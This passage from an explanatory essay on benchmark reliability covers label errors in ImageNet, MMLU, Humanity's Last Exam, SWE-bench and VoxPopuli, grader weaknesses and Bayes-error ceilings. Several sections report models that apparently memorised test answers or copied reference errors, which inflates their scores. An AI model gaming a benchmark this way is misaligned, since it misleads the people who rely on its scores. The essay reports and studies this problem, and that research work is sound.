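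Each time a filter halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern that predicted the results for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. The problem also occurs when few labels are wrong at the start. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest filters kept between 13 and 36 of its 10,000 test images, and about half of these had wrong labels.

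### Three published tests, replayed

Guo also applied the selection rules of three published tests to ImageNet's validation images.

| Test | What the rule requires | Images kept | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard | One model fails on all 324 zoomed crops | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A | One model, choosing among 200 categories, fails on ten crops | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |

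ImageNet-A is the exception because its rule lets the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories. This prevents many mistakes, at about the same rate on correctly and wrongly labelled images, so the rule keeps fewer images without becoming better at picking out wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 categories, the rule kept 6.9% of the images and the curve's prediction was within 4 percentage points of the measured 28%.

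The replays test the selection rules, not the published benchmarks, whose builders also used other images and did some checking by hand. About half of the real ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and none of the accepted answers is correct for 32% of the images Guo could check in that half. In a sample of 200 pictures from the real ImageNet-A, a volunteer judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. That figure is uncertain because the volunteer could not decide on 60 of the pictures. After the filter ran, ImageNet-A's builders had people choose clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many errors.

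Correcting ImageNet-Hard changed the scores less than its label error rate would suggest. On the images that show at least one ImageNet category, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its earlier mistakes but lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes, where it had matched a wrong label.

A test made of items that models get wrong can work if people check those items. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 that two independent relabelling projects had confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of one object. Models not used in the selection averaged 22% on the original 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 checked ones, compared with 79% on all of ImageNet. The checked set was still hard, but it had less than a tenth as many images, so small differences between models would be harder to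 detect.

### Wrong keys in exams for language models

MMLU was the standard exam for language models until they saturated it. Its error rate is roughly 6% in heavily used parts. The best-known audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025), produced a corrected set called MMLU-Redux.

Researchers can now find wrong answer keys by looking at questions where models disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 63 wrong keys, or 1.2% of the questions. The true share is probably higher, because this method can miss a wrong key when the models give the same wrong answer.

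Agreement between models does not prove that an answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both disagreed with the key on MMStar, a test with questions about images, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance. Some of those shared answers may be right, but models can also make the same mistake.

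*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, suggests that the problem Guo found with images also affects text. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions without seeing the tested models' answers. It found faults in 13% of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and in at least 55% of those that all twelve models missed. Many of the faults were ambiguities rather than wrong answer keys. An AI auditor may also make some of the same mistakes as the tested models. Removing all 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the models' ranking.

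### Failures that noise had hidden

Errors in an answer key can also lead developers to overrate a model. If a model scores 95% and its developers assume that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, they may conclude that it has mastered the task. If only 2% are wrong, the model has made real mistakes on at least 3% of the questions.

In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues argue that researchers often retire saturated tests on this assumption and so miss real failures. They cleaned questions from ten benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, on which a reliable model should score 100%. The leading models of the time still failed some simple questions. Cleaning up an easy test can therefore reveal weaknesses that a harder test with errors in its answer key would miss.

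More recent models still have this weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across four related questions.

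### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models had passed 90% on MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They asked experts in many fields for questions that leading models could not answer. According to Scale AI, they narrowed more than 70,000 trial questions to 13,000 for expert review, and then to 3,000. The final version has 2,500. When HLE was released in early 2025, every model scored below 10%.

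Questions were included only if models failed them, so wrong answer keys were likely to accumulate. In the Alibaba study *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set. Outside specialists reviewed each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to highlight disagreements. The team's experts then made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

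Many of the repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores. The published results imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on those questions and by 10 points on the text-only set as a whole. The results for most of the other models imply the same share.

Wrong answers in the answer key had made these questions look unusually hard. GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% on them before the corrections and 52.5% afterwards, above its 43.3% on the whole corrected set. Some of this gain may come from models helping to propose the corrections. No two of the seven models in the published table swapped places after the corrections.

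Not every correction is clear-cut. One question was about speeding up text generation by having a fast model draft text that a better model accepts or rejects. It asked what the acceptance rate would be if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding differs between computations on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original answer is defensible for a real machine, so the problem may have been an ambiguous question rather than a wrong answer.

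The same results give a rough ceiling for the original HLE. On the changed questions, the models' scores before correction were about 17% to 40% of their scores after it. If a perfect system could answer 17% to 40% of these questions as first released, it would score about 78% to 84% on the original test, or less if the 689 unsettled questions contain more errors. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, so the original test may have little room left to measure progress.

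HLE's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it without tools. This score cannot be compared directly with Fable's 74.2%, because the model, the questions and the use of tools all differ. Scale Labs has also prepared a version called HLE-Rolling for when models reach the limit set by errors in the original.

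### When the grader is weaker than the model

Many harder tests ask for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones, so a person or a program must decide whether each answer matches the key. Grading mistakes lower the ceiling even if the key is entirely correct.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, and the team edited 647. They set aside 247 that ordinary answer matching could not score, including 61 that originally had a picture and 115 that required a proof. When GPT-5 pointed out that a figure was missing, the automatic judges almost always marked its reply wrong.

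The team then had five models answer the other 4,181 problems and scored the answers with both GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small language model made for this test. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from faults in the problem or its reference answer. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal.

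This figure applies only to cases where the judges disagreed. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge wrongly graded about 280 of GPT-5's answers in these disagreements, or 7% of the total, plus any that both judges got wrong. An error of that size matters when leading models score about 85%. Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The judges' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where the gap reached 12 points for one model.

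A wrong reference answer can mislead even a stronger judge. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs, but others also work, such as 9 and 2, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference answer.

Even simple scoring rules can have large effects. On some tests with images, *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) changed only how the software scored replies in which it could not find a clear answer, and accuracy moved by up to 22 points. Models that always gave a clear letter were unaffected. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) made the grading in its own set of tests more robust, scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same.

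### Coding tests that reject correct programs

In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported problem in real software. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see, so the tests act as the answer key. In 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers, then selected 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

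OpenAI then investigated whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

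OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%.

Models could solve some tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was added to the software around version 4.1.

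To look for memorised solutions more systematically, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their overall scores.

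OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the software and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

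Some of the faults were tiny. In one task, the instructions called for one space at the start of a line, but the tests required two. Other tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete solution. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the solution.

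### Who can check a harder question?

Only a few specialists can check the answer to a research-level mathematics problem, whereas most people can tell whether a photograph shows a pier. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Experts first re-checked a random sample for Epoch AI and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

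The rise from 5% to 42% suggests that the earlier expert checks missed most of the errors, although the later figure may include minor faults. AI assistance reduces the scarce expert time needed to find errors, but people still have to resolve them, and Zhai and colleagues often could not. Among the HLE questions that did not pass their first check, they left about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities undecided.

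Formal proofs avoid much of this difficulty. A system writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Nobody needs to know the solution beforehand, so the test can include problems that no person has solved. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

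People must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If they leave out a necessary condition, the statement may be false, and no system can prove it. If they make the statement too weak, a system can prove it without solving the intended problem. Similarly, some of the coding tests reject correct programs and others accept incomplete ones. But checking a statement is usually much easier than solving the problem, so formal proofs can measure systems far better at mathematics than the people who set the test. People cannot check a translation or a medical diagnosis with a formal proof.

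## When is a higher score not a real gain?

Some benchmark gains are spurious because the system has only become better at matching one test's answers. On a standard speech test, the open models with the best scores also copy errors in the reference transcripts most often. But on ImageNet, models that did better on the old pictures also did better on new ones, although the gains carried over poorly to some practical uses.

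### How a score can rise by itself

A system can learn the habits of the people who produced the references, as EVA-02 did when it reproduced many of ImageNet's wrong labels. Language tests have a similar problem when the same people write the training and test questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language models on questions by writers whose work was not in the training data. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell by up to 23 points. On two other tests, accuracy fell in only about half the cases, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

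A system may also have seen the test answers during training, like the coding models that recalled the original fixes. Or its developers may have tuned it to one test's conventions, such as a preferred spelling. Researchers can also tune a model unintentionally, by trying hundreds of versions and keeping the ones that score best on a public test. Some of those versions will score best because they happen to suit that test's particular items, which researchers call adaptive overfitting.

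### Scores that are too good

A system that scores above the measurement ceiling must have matched some of the wrong labels, and the excess gives the minimum share. On a test of 1,000 items with 30 wrong labels, a system that scores 985 has matched at least 15 of them. The same reasoning applies when a label is an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, as with the "unbiased oracle" in *Are we done with ImageNet?*

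This warning sign depends on a good estimate of the label error rate, and it misses many cases. A system that copies wrong labels can still score below the ceiling because of its other mistakes. Detecting the copying requires looking at the items whose reference labels are wrong.

### Speech models that copy errors

Lebryk and colleagues did this in August 2026 for VoxPopuli, a dataset of European Parliament recordings. All six authors work for Hume AI, a speech company, and several helped build a newer voice benchmark, which they cite when they recommend private test sets. But none of the 11 open models they tested is Hume's, and they published their code.

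The researchers looked for transcript errors by running four accurate speech models and flagging each place where all four differed from the reference in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 clips: 586 wrong words, 441 omissions and 86 additions. In a subset that people had corrected by hand, 93% of the flagged errors also appeared in the human corrections. These four models were among the 11 tested, so the researchers scored each of them on errors flagged by the other three.

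The six models with the lowest word error rates, 5.4% to 5.8%, also reproduced the most reference errors, 18% to 30%. Every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The choice of panel doesn't seem to explain this. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the human corrections, from 52% for Cohere-Transcribe to 7% for Kimi-Audio.

Copying probably accounts for part of the six models' lead. The flagged errors affect about 3% of the reference words, so a model that copies 30% of these errors lowers its word error rate by about 0.9 points, and one that copies 18% lowers it by about 0.5. Copying lowers the other five models' rates by at most 0.3 points. The smallest gap between the two groups is 0.7 points.

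Lebryk and colleagues conclude that any model with a word error rate below 3% on VoxPopuli must be copying errors in the reference transcripts. The true threshold may be higher, because the panel flagged only errors that all its members agreed on. When Artificial Analysis corrected 628 VoxPopuli transcripts, Whisper Large v3's error rate fell by 5.1 points. Whisper copied only about 2% of the flagged errors, so nearly all of that fall should come from faults in the old transcripts. A perfect system might therefore have had an error rate closer to 5% on those clips with the old transcripts. The two teams used different clips and scoring rules, but the best open models may already be close to the error rate below which a model must be copying.

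### Silenced numbers and two spellings of "Mister"

The team also silenced every mention of a number in a clip, with a small margin on each side, and checked whether the model still wrote it. Cohere-Transcribe wrote the missing number in 27% of sampled VoxPopuli cases, and in 36% of those where the number was hardest to guess from the surrounding words. On LibriSpeech, a test made from audiobooks, the top models wrote about 40% of the missing numbers.

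A model could sometimes guess a number from the rest of the sentence, so the team compared the probability it gave the number when only the number was silenced with the probability when the whole recording was silenced. For Cohere-Transcribe, each character of the number was about 4.6 times as likely, on average, when the rest of the recording was audible. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the factor fell to about 1.7. Something in the original recordings apparently helped the model recover the silenced number.

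The evidence from silenced numbers is weaker for most other models. Only Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly more of these numbers from the real recordings than from synthetic copies in which new speakers read the same words.

The spelling test used words that can be written in two ways but sound the same. VoxPopuli transcripts always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech transcripts always use "Mister". A model that always uses one spelling will match only one dataset, and a model that chooses at random will match each about half the time. Six of the 11 models matched both conventions significantly more often than chance, so they must have identified the dataset from the sound of the clip. Eight models also beat chance at choosing between spellings that both occur within LibriSpeech, such as "any one" and "anyone". These choices are not transcription errors, but they would not help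 a user with different recordings.

### What sets off the copying?

If the models were simply mishearing the words, they should make the same mistakes in any setting. The team tested this by cutting each clip down to the error and one word on either side, and by adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of the full clip. They also used the original VoxPopuli procedure to collect parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. The table shows the share of reference errors that each model reproduced.

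| Model | Full clip | Shortened clip | Conversation added | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
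| Voxtral-Mini | 4% | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

Shortening the clip roughly halved copying in the top six models, so they can often recognize the right words when the surrounding audio is removed. For example, VoxPopuli's transcripts leave out the opening courtesy "thank you, Mr President". On full clips, five of the six models never wrote it, and the sixth wrote it 6% of the time. On clips cut down to the courtesy itself, they wrote it 67% to 100% of the time. Phi-4 also included it in 61% of cases when asked to translate the full clip into Spanish.

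Adding conversation nearly stopped the copying in five of the six models, but adding another VoxPopuli clip did not. Cloned voices of the test speakers triggered roughly as much copying as the real recordings, while a generic voice reading the same words triggered much less in many of the models. Cloned voices of the new speakers were often closer to the generic voice in how much copying they triggered.

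The average for the top six falls from 22% to 15% on the new recordings, while the average for the other five rises from 5% to 11%. The gap between the groups shrinks from about 17 points to 4, as expected if the top six had learned something specific to the old test. The rise among the other five is harder to explain. The panel may have flagged some correct references in the new recordings, or the new transcripts may contain errors that models are more likely to make themselves.

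The most direct evidence of a spurious gain came from changing the models' internal activity. The team compared the activity when VoxPopuli audio followed a clip with the activity when other speech did, then removed the difference from one layer of the model. This cut copying by 82% to 92% in Cohere-Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. The models then transcribed more accurately, with error rates 25% to 40% lower when measured against the corrected transcripts, but their error rates against the original transcripts rose. The method had a partial effect on Granite-Speech and none on Phi-4, so models may not all copy in the same way.

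### What the speech study leaves open

Nobody yet knows how the models came to copy the errors. Overlap between training and test speakers does not explain it. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the top six models reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others.

That result is puzzling, because the synthetic voices suggest that the models respond specifically to the test speakers. Some developers may have trained on the test recordings themselves, which would explain both findings because all the test speakers would then be equally familiar. The study has no direct evidence of this, and it lists other possibilities, including developers choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. The models that copied most also tended to have less training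 data, typically under a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR. The benchmark's own recordings may have more influence in a smaller training set. Developers would have to publish their training data for anyone to test these explanations.

### New pictures for ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, so there was good reason to suspect adaptive overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested for this with a new test set, ImageNetV2. The team collected Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the team chose 10,000 that workers had accepted about as often as the original ones.

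Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss the team estimated was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Later models therefore lost slightly less than earlier ones, when they should have lost more if they had gained their lead by fitting the old pictures.

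The ImageNetV2 experiment could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount. It also could not detect whether models had learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled, because Recht and colleagues deliberately repeated the labelling procedure. A model that had learned which of several objects in a picture the label usually refers to would probably score higher on both tests. The results are therefore compatible with the finding that only about half of each point gained by the stronger models remains after relabelling. Models had done more than fit a particular set of pictures, but they may have learned how people collected and labelled them. Part of the improvement was still real, since *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that people agreed more often with the answers of models that had higher ImageNet scores.

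### Why did the scores fall?

Two later studies suggest that much of the drop came from the new test rather than the models. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in how the team had matched the pictures. Suppose seven of ten workers accept a picture. Flickr searches return many poor examples, so a new picture with seven votes may well be a poor example that received more votes than it usually would. An ImageNet picture with seven votes has already passed an earlier selection, so it is more likely to be a good example. Matching the votes therefore made the new test harder.

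Engstrom and colleagues showed both test sets to new workers, 40 per picture. The workers accepted the old pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the original votes had slightly favoured the new ones. Correcting for this reduced the average drop in score on the new set from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. After the correction, each extra point on the old set came with 1.01 points on the new one, so the gains still carried over almost one for one.

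The other explanation for the lower scores on ImageNetV2 is that more of its pictures have several valid labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and found more than one valid label on about 48% of the ImageNetV2 pictures, compared with 16% of the original ImageNet test pictures. The models scored roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test when only the official label counted. The drop shrank to 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted, and it was less than a point for 78 models.

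This probably overstates the effect, because different teams relabelled the two sets. In an earlier sample cited by Anzaku and colleagues, Shankar's team labelled 1,000 pictures from each set and found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones. If the annotators for ImageNetV2 were more willing to accept extra labels, they would have raised the models' scores on that set and made the gap look smaller. In Shankar's own comparison, which accepted any valid label on both sets, every model still scored lower on the new pictures. Pictures with several valid labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, and their effect may overlap with that of the flaw Engstrom and colleagues found.

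### From web photographs to practical uses

ImageNetV2 tests the same skill on similar pictures, but people also use ImageNet scores to choose models for other jobs. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83% and trained each further on six practical tasks. For the models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, they estimated how much better a model did on each task for every extra point on ImageNet.

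| Task | Gain on the task from 10 more ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

Each task has its own scoring method, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A flat line can mean that a task is nearly solved, which is probably true of the satellite images, where most of the models scored above 99%. The diabetic retinopathy task still has room for improvement. Even with extra training data and other improvements, the team's best model scored 0.896 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference, while the winner of a public competition had reached 0.936. Training on more varied copies of the pictures added about 0.03, more than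 using a better ImageNet model did.

The melanoma result also depends on the measure. Better ImageNet models showed a clearer advantage in plain accuracy than in area under the curve, the measure the competition had used.

ImageNet gains can be real even if they transfer poorly to other tasks. A model may have become better at recognising objects in web photographs without becoming better at grading eye disease. Earlier research found that ImageNet gains carried over to 12 other image tests, but Fang and colleagues point out that all 12 used pictures from the web. Whether a gain is real depends on the task the score is supposed to represent, and "image recognition" is a much broader task than the one ImageNet tests.

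### How to tell the difference

Correcting the references is the most direct way to find out whether a system has been copying their errors. After the correction, the score of a system that follows the evidence should rise, while the score of one that has learned the errors should rise less or even fall. Correction does not reveal whether a system has memorised correct answers, because those answers still earn points.

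New data from the same source can expose memorisation if nobody has trained on it. Differences between systems are more informative than absolute scores, which are hard to interpret because even a careful copy like ImageNetV2 turned out to be harder than the original. On ImageNetV2 the leading models kept their advantage, but on the new parliamentary recordings the six top speech models moved much closer to the others in how often they copied errors. If the new test is labelled with the old procedure, it will have the same biases, so the new references need checking too.

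Keeping the new data private makes it useful for longer. In May 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech systems, added about 30 hours of private recordings from two data companies (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The leaderboard withholds scores for individual datasets to keep developers from tuning their systems to one company's recordings. Hugging Face acknowledges that training on similar data could still help a system, and it leaves the private recordings out of the default average.

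A third method is to remove the cue the system may have learned without changing the task, as Lebryk and colleagues did with shorter clips and different voices. This can identify the cause of a spurious gain, but researchers must guess the cue, and the altered items may be easier or harder in other ways. Results can also differ between checks. Phi-4 reproduced far fewer errors when conversation followed the clip, yet it reproduced as many on the new recordings as on the old ones. It may have learned a habit that applies to parliamentary speech in general, which a new test from the same parliament would not reveal.

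## When is there no better answer left to give?

Correcting a reference answer makes sense only if a better answer exists. Sometimes one does, because the reference is wrong. In other cases the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer, or the answer is a matter of convention. Any of the three can stop scores from rising, so a leaderboard does not show which one is the cause. To tell them apart, one can check whether more care, more information or a rule would end the disagreement.

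### Care, information or a rule

Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tumour that is visible on a scan. The patient has cancer whatever the reference diagnosis is, so a system that flags the tumour is right and its improvement is real. Researchers can test whether a reference is wrong by having better-qualified people re-examine the item or by obtaining independent evidence, such as a biopsy.

If a lorry drives past while someone says either "fifteen" or "fifty", and the recording preserves only the first syllable, a listener can only guess which word the speaker said. To test for this kind of case, researchers can check whether careful judges stay divided when they have the same input, then give them more, such as the recording from a second microphone. If the judges then agree, the original input lacked the information.

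This test can mislead, because people may fail to use information that the input contains. That may have happened in the Norwegian mammogram study, where an AI marked the sites of some later cancers that radiologists could not see even in hindsight. If a system keeps finding the right answer on new cases, the input must have contained more information than the experts could see.

Some disagreements are instead about convention. ImageNet has separate categories for cliffs and promontories, and a photograph of a steep headland could belong to either. Two geologists could survey the site, agree on every measurement and still choose different words. Only a definition would settle the matter, and another definition might settle it the other way. A disagreement is about convention if judges who have all the relevant facts still need a written rule before they agree. On such items, "more accurate"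 means only "closer to the usage of a particular group". Equally good translations pose a similar problem.

### The error that no system can avoid

The lowest error rate that any system could achieve from a given input is called the Bayes error. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability, given the input, that the right answer is yes. The best strategy is to give the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Averaging over all items gives:

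Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

With more than two possible answers, the error on each item is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest answer.

Suppose that 70% of competent listeners hear word A in a noisy recording and 30% hear B, and that the speaker actually said A in 70% of such recordings and B in the rest. A system that always answers A is right 70% of the time, and no system can beat that except by luck. A system that randomly answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If half the items in a test are like this and the rest are clear, the lowest expected error rate any system can reach (the Bayes error) is 15%.

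The calculation fails if the votes do not match the real odds. If every item is clear but each annotator carelessly gets 10% of them wrong, the votes split about 90 to 10 and the formula gives a Bayes error of 10%, although a careful system could get everything right. If all the annotators mishear a word in the same way, their votes are unanimous and the formula gives an error of zero.

Too few votes also distort the estimate. If only three people judge the noisy recording, there is a 37% chance that they all agree, which puts the estimated error at zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which puts it at 33%. The estimated error averages 21%, well below the true 30%.

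When the answer is a convention, the limit also depends on how many people supply the reference. If 70% of people would call the headland in a picture a cliff and the reference is one randomly chosen person's answer, the best possible score is 70%. If the reference is a majority vote of five people, "cliff" wins 84% of the time, so the best possible score rises to 84%. More voters would not raise the limit for the noisy recording, because they would nearly always choose A and the speaker would still have said B in 30% of cases.

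### What votes can measure

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimated the Bayes error by applying the formula directly to the share of people who chose each answer. They proved that the estimate is right on average if those shares are the true probabilities. Random errors in the shares generally bias the estimate, but the bias disappears if researchers also know which answer is more likely for each item.

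Ishida and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, using votes from about 50 people per picture. They regrouped the ten categories into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows an animal. On all four, the error rate of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, was below the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set. Its error rose on a new set of pictures but stayed below the estimated Bayes error.

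The team found a likelier explanation in how people had labelled the pictures. The original labels began as search terms for full-size pictures, while the 50 voters saw only copies shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and were often less sure. When the team scored the model against labels drawn from the voters' answers, its error matched the estimated limit or slightly exceeded it. But the model also had only the small pictures, so those pictures must have contained more information than the voters used. The estimated limit therefore applied to predicting a voter's answer, not to recognising what the picture showed.

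A later paper, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), tries to correct unreliable probabilities by calibrating them before applying the formula. Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, answers rated 80% likely are right 80% of the time. The paper also shows why calibration is not enough. If half the pictures in a set clearly show animals and half clearly do not, rating every picture 50% likely to show an animal is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

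### How close are emotion classifiers to the limit?

Emotion labels have all these difficulties. GoEmotions averages only 3.4 annotators per text, and their disagreements come from both carelessness and real ambiguity. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* used half of each text's annotators to estimate the limit and the other half to score the classifier, so that the same mistakes would not affect both. A widely used classifier got 38.8% of the labels wrong when the emotions were sorted into seven groups.

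The share of that error that appeared irreducible ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the method. A share of 1 would mean that the classifier could not improve. Using the raw votes gave about 0.52, and removing estimated carelessness without correcting for the small number of votes gave 0.38. Methods that corrected for the small number of votes gave 0.90 to 1.03. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible system, so the study treats it as a warning of a problem with the estimate or the test.

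The choice of classifier also affects the share. Under one of the methods, the share ranged from 0.73 to 1.01 across five classifiers. This is partly because a weak classifier makes more avoidable mistakes, so the irreducible ones make up less of its total. Because the estimates depend so much on these choices, the study's only firm figure is the minimum of about 33%.

The irony task had seemed to have more irreducible error than the offensiveness task, but after a correction for careless labelling, the lowest estimates for the two were almost the same, at 13.9% and 13.7%. Much of the apparent ambiguity of irony may therefore have come from careless labelling.

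### Binding strength: which repeats should count?

Under fixed conditions, a compound binds to a protein with a definite strength, so a true answer exists. Chemists can repeat the measurement to estimate how noisy it is, but the estimate depends heavily on which repeats they compare.

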